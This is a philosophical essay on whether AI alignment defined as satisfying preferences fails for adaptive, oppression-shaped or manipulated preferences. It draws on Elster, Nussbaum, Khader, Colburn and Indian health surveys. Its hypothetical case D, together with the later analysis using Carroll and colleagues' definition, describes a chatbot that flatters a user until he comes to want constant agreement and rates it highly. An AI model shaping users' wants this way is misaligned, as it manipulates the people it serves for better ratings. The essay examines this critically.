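# Adaptive, deformed and manipulated preferences as objections to AI that satisfies preferences

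## The objection and the definition of alignment it attacks

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act reliably according to the values of the people they serve. Because "values" is vague, many researchers replace it with the more precise idea of preferences. On their definition, a system is aligned when it satisfies the preferences of its user, or of all the people it serves. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this approach preferentist, a term from the philosophy of welfare, where preferentism is the view that a person's life goes well when they get what they prefer.

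The objection starts from how people form their preferences. Someone with few options may stop wanting what she cannot have (an adaptive preference). People who live under oppression may come to want things that help keep them oppressed (a deformed preference). Another agent may produce a want in someone by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning (a manipulated preference). Under the preferentist definition, a system that serves such wants perfectly is perfectly aligned. Many philosophers, and some AI researchers, think that such a system can still fail the person badly, and they conclude that alignment cannot consist in satisfying preferences.

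### Preference, utility and reward

A preference is an attitude of wanting one option more than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". This differs from calling a single thing good, and from claiming that X is better than Y no matter who is judging. People express preferences through their words and actions, and economists have often relied on the actions. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a choice. Under the simplest rule, X counts as at least as good as Y for a person if she picks X from some set of options that also contains Y.

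Under that recipe, a choice is evidence only about the options that were available. If nobody ever offered a girl a place at school, her not attending doesn't show whether she wanted to. The objection depends on a harder case, in which someone finally offers her a place and she turns it down.

If a person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, a utility function can summarise them by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers. One condition is completeness, which means she can rank any two options. Another is transitivity, which means that if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the most famous theorem of this type. It covers risky choices, where a person who meets the conditions picks whatever has the highest expected utility (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).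 The numbers only represent her preferences, so a utility of 10 does not mean ten units of happiness. None of the conditions concerns how she came to have those preferences. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, expected utility theory covers how to act on preferences but gives no guidance on where they should come from.

A reward function plays a similar part in a learning system, which treats the function's score as representing what people want and tries to maximise it. Usually, the function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the utility of a course of events is the sum of those numbers.

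### How economists came to measure welfare by preferences

Earlier economists largely agreed that people seek pleasure, and they used "utility" to mean the amount of it. On this view, a person preferred X to Y because X gave more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure accurately, so social scientists should make do with rankings. John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen took this argument further in 1934, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. By then, however, preference had become the basic notion and utility a way of representing it.

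Welfare economics, which judges policies and institutions by how well off they make people, inherited this vocabulary. A person's utility is now "no more than an index" of how well her preferences are satisfied, in the words of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998). Cost-benefit analysis goes further and infers people's preferences from what they are willing to pay. The measure has moral as well as practical appeal because it lets each person say what is good for her. An official who wants to overrule her for her own good has to face the charge of paternalism.

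Preference satisfaction has obvious problems as a theory of what makes a life go well. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject it because people often want things for reasons other than their own interest, and because people with false beliefs may prefer what is worse for them. They defend welfare economics on the weaker claim that preferences are *evidence* of welfare, and reliable evidence only when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replied that this does not yet fully solve the problem.

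Other writers keep the stronger theory but count only informed preferences, the ones a person would have with full information and sound reasoning. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) argues for this version and notes that philosophers and welfare economists still often rely on preference-satisfaction theories. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, rejects even this version, along with the economists' rule that one policy is better for a person than another exactly when the person would choose it.

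In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) traces preference-based AI alignment back to this tradition, and the dispute over whether preferences are evidence of what is good for people carries over. If they are, a designer may set a preference aside when the person was in a bad position to judge, as someone who has been deprived all their life may well be. But if alignment consists in satisfying preferences, the designer has no further standard that could justify setting one aside.

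### Two forms of the definition

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues state the preferentist definition of alignment in two forms. A system with a single principal (the person on whose behalf it acts) is aligned if it acts to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. They call this preference matching. A system with many principals should maximise the satisfaction of their preferences in aggregate.

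The many-person form needs a rule for adding people up, and its defenders in AI usually take theirs from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that utility functions can represent each person's preferences and the system's too, and that everyone holds the same beliefs about the facts. Add a requirement of unanimity: if everybody prefers X to Y, so must the system. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

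U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Each weight w is a number that does not vary with the outcome x. Harsanyi also argued that the weights should be equal because a neutral judge should imagine having the same chance of being any of the people concerned.

Under unanimity, if everyone in a community has come to prefer life without schooling, a system that serves that community must also rank it above life with schooling. The fixed weights cause a different problem. Each weight applies to a person's whole utility function, so the formula cannot give a woman's preferences about food full weight while discounting her preferences about education. A designer who wants to do that has to alter the woman's utility function before it enters the sum, and must justify the change on grounds outside the formula.

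### Who holds the view

Critics sometimes invent the position they attack, so it is worth checking that researchers hold this one.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell stated this definition of alignment most plainly in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), as three principles for designing AI. His later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* repeats them. First, the machine's only objective is "to maximize the realization of human preferences." Second, the machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are. Third, human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Russell and his collaborators work this out mathematically in what they call assistance games. In the basic version, a robot has to maximise the payoffs, but only the human knows what they are. The robot begins with a probability distribution over what the human might want and updates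 it as the two interact.

The robot's uncertainty helpfully gives it an incentive to defer to people and to let them switch it off. But the robot is uncertain only about what people prefer. If it became sure that a woman preferred no schooling, it would act on that preference, because the game contains nothing else to be unsure about. Russell mentions extensions for people who choose badly or do not yet know what they want, but these still aim at what the person prefers. He does recognize much of the problem, and his open questions include how to decide for someone whose preferences change and how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

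Most practical work uses a simpler idea, learning from human feedback. Developers show people pairs of outputs from a model and ask which is better. From the answers they fit a reward model, a program that predicts such judgements as a score, and then they train the main system to produce outputs that score highly. To get from choices to scores they commonly assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that people pick the better option more often than not but make errors:

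P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The probability of choosing c rises exponentially with its expected utility, and β sets how reliable the chooser is. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows without limit the chance of error falls to zero. With β = 1, if a person picks one answer over another 88% of the time, the implied utility gap between them is about 2. The calculation uses only how often she picks each answer, so the implied gap can be the same for someone who has thought hard about what kind of answers help her and someone who has simply got used to flattery.

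Zhi-Xuan and colleagues qualify this objection themselves. The people who rate outputs for AI developers mostly answer questions such as whether a reply follows the instructions or is harmless, rather than reporting what they would like as users. So in practice the method often teaches role norms (standards for how a system in a given role, such as an assistant, ought to behave whatever its user prefers), even though its inventors describe it as alignment with preferences. The objection therefore applies more strongly to that description than to much of current practice, but it applies fully to a system that learns from its own users' approval.

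In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common the description is. They began with four much-cited papers, including the ones that established learning from human feedback, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They dropped those that used the term "value alignment" only in passing, which left 94. Two of the five annotators, all co-authors, then read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines values and whether it treats them as revealed preferences or as principles.

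| What the papers do | Share of papers | Raw agreement between annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Use utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Let preferences stand in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Neither define nor describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Treat values as static | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

Kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. It is low when nearly all the answers fall on one side, even if the annotators seldom differ, so the 0.47 for preferences is less bad than it looks. That explanation doesn't apply to the bottom row, where the annotators agreed about half the time on whether a paper treats values as static. This is unfortunate because that question bears most directly on preferences that adapt.

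The sample is a bigger worry than the annotation, because papers that cite the founding work on human feedback tend to use human feedback. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the figure for utility maximisation is unsurprising, since maximising a learned reward is part of the method. The 82% therefore describes one large family of research up to 2024, not everyone who works on alignment. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a separate review of 172 articles, also found that computer scientists often use "value alignment" to mean matching a system's behaviour to human desires, and that they often use the term imprecisely. This is enough evidence to show that the objection attacks a definition researchers do use.

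### Four cases

Critics of preferentism need some other measure of how a person is doing. The best-known one, from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, is the person's capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to do or be things they have reason to value, such as being healthy or educated. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the one who fasts has the capability to eat.

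Arguments about adapted wants go wrong easily when they rest on a single vivid example. It helps to keep four imaginary people in view.

In case A, an AI assistant that runs a public education programme offers free classes to a woman who grew up where girls did not go to school. She says she doesn't want them. She is not lying, and nobody is threatening her. The assistant's objective is to satisfy her preferences, so it drops the subject. If there is only one place and a neighbour wants it, an assistant following the aggregate form of the definition gives the neighbour the place and counts no loss to the woman. Her preference looks adaptive, and it may also be deformed if other people benefit from keeping her uneducated.

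In case B, a man who became disabled some years ago is content. He prefers his current life to one organised around recovery, and he tells his assistant to stop suggesting treatments. His preferences changed to fit his narrower options, as the woman's did in case A, but it would be insulting to tell him that his contentment is a symptom.

The woman in case C decided that wanting more was making her miserable and spent years training herself to want little. The social theorist Jon Elster calls this character planning, which means deliberately changing one's own desires rather than having them change unnoticed. She may behave exactly like someone who learned in poverty not to ask for things.

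In case D, a chatbot user has come to want constant agreement. After the chatbot praised his ideas for months, he began to find disagreement unpleasant. Now he gives high ratings to answers that agree with him, and the chatbot supplies more of them. The system that satisfies his preference also produced it. Russell similarly claims that the algorithms that select social media content learn to manipulate people so that their clicks become more predictable. He offers no measurements in that essay, and case D should count as a possibility until someone produces evidence.

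On the preferentist definition, a system that gives these four people what they want is aligned with all of them. Many readers will want to object in cases A and D but not in B and C. That distinction is hard to draw, because cases A and B have the same basic structure and a record of choices might not distinguish A from C. Rejecting every preference that circumstances helped to form would leave hardly any.

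The preferentist can reply that a system should satisfy informed preferences, such as what the woman in case A would want if she knew what schooling is like. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works when preferences change through learning. It does not settle what a system should do when a person's informed preferences themselves shift with an oppressive or addictive environment.

Anyone who has to judge a system that serves people like these has several questions to settle, and the later ones depend on the earlier:

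1. Is the preference adaptive, deformed or manipulated, or is it an ordinary one?
2. How good is the evidence that people in such circumstances really do come to want less?
3. If the preference has adapted, how much weight does it still deserve?
4. What does a system that learns from choices and ratings do with it?
5. Does the system gain, by its own objective, from changing what the person wants, and has it in fact done so?
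6. Given those answers, is the system aligned?
7. If satisfying preferences is the wrong target, what should designers aim at instead?

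## Telling adaptive, deformed and manipulated preferences from ordinary ones

Drought or poverty can lead people to want less without anyone planning it. Manipulation requires someone to do the manipulating, but it can succeed with a person who has every option open, like the chatbot user in case D. A single preference can also be adaptive, deformed and manipulated at once. For example, a girl may grow up not wanting to go to school if her government bars girls from school and also broadcasts programmes that exploit their fear of shaming their families.

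Philosophers have mostly tried to recognise adaptive preferences by how the person acquired them or by what they are for. Both approaches get some cases wrong.

### Elster's fox

In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes – Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants* (1982) and his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) to argue against theories that measure welfare by satisfied wants. The fox loses nothing under such a theory if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he thought he couldn't have them, so his preferences are a poor reason for giving them to somebody else.

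Elster's test requires an observer to find out what caused a preference. The preference is adaptive if an option was out of reach when the person formed it, this made her rank the option lower, and she didn't intend the change. Elster thinks a drive causes the change, because wanting many things one can't have is hard to live with and the mind relieves the tension without the person deciding to. The woman in case C noticed the tension and set out to change her desires, so she was planning her character.

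Elster offers two rough signs for telling adaptation from deliberate character planning. Adaptation tends to leave people meeker than their situation requires. It also usually works by disparaging what they cannot have, whereas someone planning her character tries to appreciate what she has. He concedes that in general one has to examine the process itself, and that direct evidence about it is usually unavailable, so he suggests some indirect checks.

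One check is whether the person is free to do otherwise. If a woman wants to stay at home, is free to stay or leave, and knows this, then necessity cannot have shaped her want. In case A, the programme has just offered the woman a place, so she is now free to study or not. On a literal reading of the check, her preference isn't adaptive, even though she formed it when school was closed to her. The obvious fix is to consider what she was free to do at that time. She then fails the check, but failing proves little, because people often want things they would have had to do anyway.

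Another check compares a person's preferences under two sets of options, S₁ and S₂. Write x P₁ y for "she prefers x to y when her options are S₁", and P₂ for the same thing under S₂. Elster tentatively proposes that her preferences are autonomous only if there is no pair x and y for which:

x P₁ y and y P₂ x

Under Elster's condition, a change in a person's options may turn a preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference, but it may not reverse a preference. A fox who gives up on grapes, for example, should not also switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. In Elster's grimmer example, a free man ranks freedom first, being a prisoner in a concentration camp second, and being a guard there last. Once imprisoned, he ranks being a guard first, freedom second, and being a prisoner last. He now prefers being a guard to both alternatives, which reverses two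 of his earlier preferences. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment while still ranking being a guard below both, Elster would credit him with Stoic self-mastery.

The man in case B may well fail this check. Before he became disabled, he might have ranked a life organised around recovery above his present life, and he now ranks them the other way round. There is nothing to compare yet for the woman in case A, because she had lived with only one set of options until the offer.

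A flip can also come from learning. Elster discusses a farm labourer who doesn't want to move to the city, and Amartya Sen's remark that reluctance to move need not mean lasting dislike. Suppose the labourer moves and comes to prefer the city. Sending him back to the farm will restore his old preference if he has merely got used to the city, but won't by itself restore it if he has learned something about city life. For case A this suggests a trial term at school, after which the woman goes home and the programme asks her again. Elster likes such experiments but thinks that people whom a government moved between town and country every second year would have less character, even though they would choose with more information. He also notes that some addictions don't reverse, so if the user in case D still had a taste for flattery after giving up the chatbot, that would not show that the user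 had learned anything.

Experience may justify the man's preference in case B. If he would still think his disabled years were good after being cured, he has probably learned something that other people don't know. But if he adjusted without noticing, his preference is adaptive by Elster's definition however well he now lives, and that classification looks like a mistake.

### Whether the preference could survive its explanation

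Elster's distinction between adaptation and character planning is less clear than it looks. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, found three versions of the distinction in Elster's writing and rejected them all. Elster calls adaptation a causal process, but character planning presumably has causes too. He describes adaptation as happening behind the person's back, but hunger also arises that way. And he suggests that drives shape adaptive preferences, while a planner acts on preferences about her own preferences. Colburn challenges this last version with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife raised to be obedient does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to have no disobedient desires, and the second desire suppresses the first without her noticing. She would count as planning her character under Elster's criterion.

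Colburn also complains that Elster never defines autonomy. Elster treats it as whatever remains after removing the desires that suspect mechanisms produced, which doesn't help us decide which mechanisms are suspect. Colburn defines a person as autonomous if she decides for herself what is valuable and lives accordingly. She need not have reflected on it. A scientist who never consciously weighed cancer research against a career as a pianist can still have decided for herself, if she would endorse her choice on reflection and nothing interferes with that reflection.

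One thing that interferes is what Colburn calls covert influence. An influence is covert if it could explain the preference only if it stayed hidden. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream adverts during a film. The audience wants ice cream in the interval and assumes this is because ice cream is nice. If the manager tells them about the adverts, they may still want it, but they must then either find a reason of their own or regard the want as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour once he realises his only ground for believing it is that he can't reach them.

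To use the test, an observer writes down the best available explanation of the preference and compares it with the person's own. The observer then asks whether the observer's explanation would still hold if the person heard and accepted it. In case A, the result depends on what the woman says. If she says that school is useless to women, and believes it only because school was never open to her, the influence was covert. But she might agree that this is why she didn't want to go, and add that she now has a farm to run and no wish to start. In that case the influence isn't covert, and she passes. The woman in case C passes easily. The man in case D probably fails, since he thinks he likes the chatbot's answers because they are right about his ideas.

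Colburn's test leaves out some people, and the most worrying are those who know exactly what has happened to them. Someone may understand that her society will never give her anything and deliberately train herself to stop asking. Elster's test leaves her out too, but David Zimmerman (2003) argues in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* that resigning oneself to oppression on purpose can also compromise autonomy. Colburn's test can also catch too many people. It would still catch the man in case B if he became content through a process that works only when nobody notices it, but has since found friends, work and excellent reasons for liking his life. Elster points out that wishful thinking can produce a belief that happens to be true and well supported, and the same should hold for preferences.

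An observer who knows nothing about a person's past can still check whether a preference fits with the rest of what she wants. Luc Bovens (1992), in *Sour Grapes and Character Planning*, argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and that sour grapes does not. The fox presumably still likes ripe grapes in general and has no reason of his own for ranking these last. If the woman in case A is saving to send her daughters to school and tells everyone that reading is the best thing a person can learn, her refusal clashes with her own reasons. Such a clash is a useful warning sign but a weak test, because dieters and smokers have clashing preferences without any deprivation, and a thorough enough upbringing can make a girl's preferences fit together perfectly.

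### Nussbaum's list

A person can fail all of these tests and still want something that is good for her. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, therefore compares what a person wants with a list of central capabilities, which includes bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason and the education people need to think for themselves. A preference that would leave someone without one of these capabilities is a bad basis for policy, however sincerely she holds it.

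Her chapter on the subject in *Women and Human Development* (2000) draws on women she met in India. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage and thought of abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work, and did not complain because she thought this would never change. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, malnourished women without reliable clean water did not consider themselves malnourished until a government programme reached them. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

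Nussbaum takes a position between two views. Subjective welfarism gives all existing preferences equal standing in politics, so Jayamma's acceptance of her wages becomes a reason to leave them alone. What Nussbaum calls platonism treats what people want as irrelevant to what is good for them. She gives desire a limited part in justifying the list, and thinks it matters that the women in Andhra Pradesh would not choose to go back. That case does not settle much by itself, though, because the women may always have preferred clean water and not known that anyone could provide it. If so, they lacked information, and their preferences were never at fault.

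Nussbaum's political goal is capability, so a person may decline to use an opportunity as long as she still has it. In case A, the woman's "no" is a good reason not to put her in a classroom, but not to close the programme or, perhaps, to give away the only place. If an assistant permanently drops the subject because she refused, she comes close to losing the opportunity itself. The woman in case C wants little but could have more, so her preferences raise no problem.

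Case B is harder. The man has lost nothing by declining treatment if it stays available, but a list that includes health and free movement could lead officials to treat disability itself as a shortfall and his contentment as a mistake. The test also wrongly includes a well-informed woman who takes a lifelong vow of obedience, because she gives up the capability permanently. Elster would call her vow precommitment rather than adaptation, because her preferences caused the restriction instead of resulting from it.

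The test misses the preference created by the cinema's hidden adverts, because wanting ice cream deprives nobody of a central capability. It also misses the man's in case D, unless the flattery eventually damages his ability to think critically about his own life, which would count as a loss of practical reason.

### Khader's three conditions

Serene Khader (2011), in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, combines a test of content with a test of origin. On her definition a preference is adaptive if

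1. it is inconsistent with basic flourishing,
2. the person formed it in conditions that do not favour basic flourishing, and
3. we believe she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it critically and experienced better conditions.

Khader drops Elster's requirement that the process be unconscious, and she doesn't require the person to be irrational. She also avoids saying that the bad conditions caused the preference, because that would make people look like mere victims of their circumstances. She keeps her account of flourishing vague and expects outsiders to fill it in by deliberating with the people concerned.

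Khader also describes three mistakes outsiders make. They may assume that a choice shows what someone wants overall when that person is only making the best of a bad situation. They may overlook a trade-off that circumstances force on someone. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband because she would lose his income and her physical safety if she refused. Outsiders may also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

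The first two conditions plausibly hold in case A, at least if basic flourishing includes some education. The third is a prediction, and offering a place on the programme is not enough to confirm it. The preference in case B fails the first condition because a contented disabled life can be a flourishing one. Anyone who thinks otherwise is probably making the third mistake. Case C also fails the first condition, unless the woman has trained herself to go hungry. Case D mostly falls outside the definition, because a taste for agreement is compatible with basic flourishing.

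In a review of the book, Ann Cudd objects that Khader still counts too many preferences as adaptive. Khader allows that a rational choice can come from an adaptive preference, and says that the remedy in such cases is to change the person's conditions and leave the preference alone. Cudd asks why we should call the preference adaptive if nothing is wrong with it and the person is simply choosing under bad conditions. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* makes a similar complaint, using the case of a mother who cannot feed her daughter and marries her to a man with a stable income because she sees no other way to keep the girl alive. Khader's taxonomy classifies this as an adaptive preference, but it seems much more natural to say that the mother wants what most mothers want and has terrible options.

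The third condition may also leave people out. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses poor women who still prefer subordination to men after gaining access to small loans. If a woman's preference is so deep that better conditions would not change it, it does not meet the third condition, although it looks like the worst case of all. Khader could reply, correctly, that a loan is a very partial improvement. But she admits that some people do not prefer flourishing at all and are the difficult cases for her theory.

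Cudd and Khader also disagree about autonomy. Khader worries that development workers who regard poor women as lacking autonomy will press them to abandon their values. Cudd answers that this confuses two questions, since pressing people to abandon their values may be wrong even if their preferences are not autonomous. Her logic seems right, but some survey evidence supports Khader. In *Adaptive Preferences*, a study of how ordinary people judge a woman who endures domestic violence, respondents often attributed adaptive attitudes to her and tended to see them as rational, free and true to who she was. These responses suggest that "adaptive" and "not autonomous" are separate ideas, though popular opinion cannot settle what autonomy is.

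### What "deformed" adds

All of these tests concern the person who has the preference. Cudd focuses more on how the preference affects the rest of an oppressed group. She says that when people come to prefer their oppressive circumstances, they act in ways that prolong those circumstances, and taking away what they claim to want then seems cruel. She faults Khader for overlooking how such preferences harm others by reinforcing oppression.

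To tell whether a preference is deformed, we have to ask whether oppression shaped it and whether acting on it helps the oppression continue. Jayamma's acceptance of low pay is a good candidate because it makes underpaying the woman beside her easier for the kiln. The woman's preference in case A would be deformed if, for example, men in the village depend on women's unpaid work and other families cite her refusal as proof that women don't want school.

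The men need not have planned this. Elster argues that rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but that this benefit does not explain the contentment. The subjects become content because they find permanent frustration unbearable. Someone can therefore hold a deformed preference even though no one set out to deform it.

Anita Superson doubts that full information would correct such desires. Khader attributes to her and other writers the view that people with these preferences generally feel unentitled to what is good for them. Khader herself thinks they feel unentitled to some goods but not others, and Nussbaum's example of Jayamma supports her. Jayamma put up with unfair wages but fiercely defended her bodily integrity, so it would have been a mistake to judge her whole character by her attitude to pay.

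Taken alone, this test wrongly includes a nurse who loves her work and has thought about how a sexist upbringing steered her towards it and how her willingness to do it helps keep nurses' pay low. It also wrongly leaves out a refugee who still cannot bring herself to ask for a doctor years after escaping the regime that taught her not to. Her preference no longer sustains anyone's oppression, but the regime plainly damaged it.

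### Manipulation, with and without intent

Elster quotes the political theorist Steven Lukes, who regards getting other people to have the desires you want them to have as the supreme exercise of power. Elster doubts that rulers can do this on purpose. Following the historian Paul Veyne, he argues that rulers' behaviour may instil useful beliefs in their subjects only as long as the rulers are not trying to do so. Advertising is an obvious counterexample, but Elster's distinction still holds between adaptation, which comes from within the person, and manipulation by someone else.

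Teachers can shape their students' preferences without manipulating them, so manipulation requires more than a preference coming from someone else. Writers on the subject have proposed several further criteria, some of which assume that the manipulator has a mind. An AI system may have no settled intentions, so it matters which criteria still apply to it.

| Criterion | Does it apply to a machine without settled intentions? | A case it wrongly includes | A case it wrongly leaves out |
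|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, because it concerns what the affected person can know | A smoker asks a hypnotist to remove his craving | A user knows that a chatbot flatters everyone and comes to need the flattery anyway |
| Exploited weakness | Yes, because one can study which people the outputs work on, and why | An app uses a smoker's fear of losing a deposit, at his own request | A fraudster forges evidence good enough to fool any careful reader |
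| Intent | Doubtful | A teacher sets out to make her pupils love reading | A chatbot with no intentions produces a craving for praise |
| Incentive | Yes, because one can examine the system's objective | A piano teacher earns more when her pupils come to love the piano | A chatbot wears down a user's confidence although its score does not depend on it |
| Harm | Yes, given a standard of harm | An honest diagnosis leaves a patient afraid to travel | A cinema's hidden adverts make people want ice cream |

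The last criterion creates a problem for preferentists. If a person does well by getting what he prefers, then someone who acquires an easily satisfied preference and gets it satisfied has not been harmed. A preferentist can call case D harmful only by appealing to the preferences the man had before, or to those he would have with better information, and must then explain why they count for more than his present ones.

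In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll, Alan Chan and colleagues identify incentives, intent, covertness and harm as the main ingredients in existing ideas of manipulation. They define a system as manipulative when it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. An investigator can therefore assess intent from the system's behaviour, without deciding whether it has a mind. The definition does not require harm, so a system can manipulate someone into wanting something harmless.

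In case D the chatbot gains from having a user who is easy to please, and he doesn't realise why he likes its answers. The remaining condition is that the chatbot acts as if it meant to change him. There would be good evidence of this if it flattered him even when a frank answer would have earned a better rating that day, and the flattery improved its ratings only later, once he had come to dislike disagreement. If it merely gave the reply likely to please him each time, the change in him could be a side effect. The system would then not be manipulative under this definition, although he would be no better off. That seems too lenient for anyone who wants to know whether to trust the resulting preference. Colburn's test is more useful for that purpose because it concerns only the explanation of the man's want.

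### The four cases compared

| Test | A: woman who declines school | B: contented disabled man | C: woman who trained herself to want little | D: user who wants agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed adjustment to few options (Elster) | Adaptive, if judged by her options when she formed it | Adaptive, unless he learned from experience | Ordinary | Not adaptive, since he had other options |
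| Coherence with other preferences (Bovens) | Suspect if she values schooling for others | Probably ordinary | Ordinary | Suspect if he still wants his ideas to be good |
| Covert explanation (Colburn) | Suspect if she could not accept the real explanation | Suspect on the same condition | Ordinary | Suspect |
| Central capabilities (Nussbaum) | Bad basis for removing the opportunity | Ordinary if treatment stays available | Ordinary | Ordinary unless he loses the ability to reflect |
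| Flourishing, conditions and likely change (Khader) | Adaptive if better conditions would probably change it | Ordinary | Ordinary unless she neglects basic needs | Mostly outside the test |
| Sustaining oppression (Cudd) | Deformed if it helps to keep women uneducated | Not deformed, on the facts given | Not deformed | Not deformed |
| Acting as if to change the person covertly (Carroll and colleagues) | Not manipulated | Not manipulated | Not manipulated | Manipulated if the chatbot's behaviour fits that pattern |

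The verdicts on case C are so uniform partly because she is described as having chosen freely. If she had trained herself to want little because her family punished her for asking, Zimmerman's objection would apply.

For most purposes, Khader's test is the best place to start with deprivation, after setting aside forced trade-offs like the mother's. It gives the right answer in case B and does not require reconstructing an unconscious process. It is little use against manipulation, where Colburn's question about hidden explanations works better. Both need information that a log of choices and ratings would not contain. For the woman in case A, someone would have to know what she was free to do as a girl, how she explains her refusal, and what she would say after a term at school.

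## Checking whether people in deprivation do come to want less

Surveys seldom collect that kind of history. They ask people how healthy they are, or how satisfied with life, and researchers argue about what the answers mean. The answers are easy to misread because several things can change when someone lives with very little. They may *feel* satisfied. They may *report* that they are satisfied, whether because they feel it or out of pride or fear. They may *rank* options differently, as the woman in case A ranks staying at home above school. Or they may stop *aspiring* to things that nobody is offering them.

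The objection to preferentism concerns people's rankings and aspirations, but most of the evidence concerns their feelings and reports. Neither can simply be inferred from the other, because people may be cheerful and still want a different life, or miserable without wanting anything in particular.

In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), Sen explains why one might expect deprived people to want less. They may be used to inequality, unaware that anything could change, or resigned to their fate. It then makes sense for them to take pleasure in small mercies, and limiting their desires to what seems feasible avoids much disappointment. But Sen's list mixes different conditions, since someone who doesn't know that her illness is curable has not reduced her desires.

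### The widows near Calcutta

Researchers from the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people's health at Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after famine struck Bengal. Lal and Seal published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). Sen noticed a strange contrast between widowers and widows. Of the widowers, 45.6% ranked their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of the widows, none of whom chose "indifferent". Nussbaum gives these figures, citing a 1984 essay by Sen, and Pomona College reproduces them in course notes on the two writers.

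Widows in India complained roughly one-eighteenth as often as widowers, even though the widows tended to be worse fed and in worse health than most people. They may have complained less because they had come to regard hunger and weakness as normal for a widow.

The widows' answers could have other explanations. A widow who depended on her in-laws might not have wanted to complain in front of them. Widows may also have been younger than widowers, since women often married older men. Sen mentions the observation that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her personal welfare, may answer for her whole family. The Pomona notes add that the women may have had other priorities rather than being mistaken about their needs.

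People's health usually ranges from good to terrible with plenty in between, so if no widow chose "indifferent", the widows were probably not using the scale as the widowers did. The evidence about these women's real health is also indirect, because it comes from how widows generally fared. And a health rating isn't a preference, so a widow who called herself well may still have wanted more to eat.

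### Kerala, Bihar and the United States

Sen later made a similar argument about much larger populations. In *Health* (2002), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, he compared two Indian states. Kerala had the highest literacy in India and the longest life expectancy, about 74 years. It also had by far the highest rate of self-reported illness, even within age groups, so Keralans' longer lives can't fully explain the difference. Bihar, which had poor schools and hospitals and short life expectancy, had among the lowest rates. People in the United States reported more illness than Keralans, disease by disease. Anyone who relied on self-reports would have to conclude that Bihar was the healthiest of the three.

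The places where people die youngest have the lowest rates of reported illness. If people reported illness whenever they had it, those rates should normally be the highest, so many people in Bihar are probably living with illnesses they don't mention. Adaptation could produce this pattern, because someone who has coughed for ten years and never seen a doctor may stop thinking of the cough as something to complain about.

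Some of the contrast may have more mundane causes. Infant deaths lower life expectancy a lot but reveal little about how adults feel. The dates in Sen's charts also don't match. The life expectancy figures are from the mid-1990s, while the reports of illness are from the mid-1970s for India and the mid-1980s for the United States.

Still, the order of the states has lasted. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, went through national surveys from 1953 to 2014 and found Kerala reporting well above the national average and Bihar well below it. This held even though the surveys changed their definition of illness. Early ones looked for people who were confined to bed or couldn't carry on as normal, whereas later ones accepted any departure from what the person felt to be well-being. *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their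 determinants* gives more recent rates, in reported illnesses per 1,000 people:

| Year | Kerala | India | Kerala's rate as a multiple of India's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 112 | 56 | 2.0 |
| 2004 | 266 | 95 | 2.8 |
| 2014 | 370 | 106 | 3.5 |
| 2018 | 294 | 79 | 3.7 |

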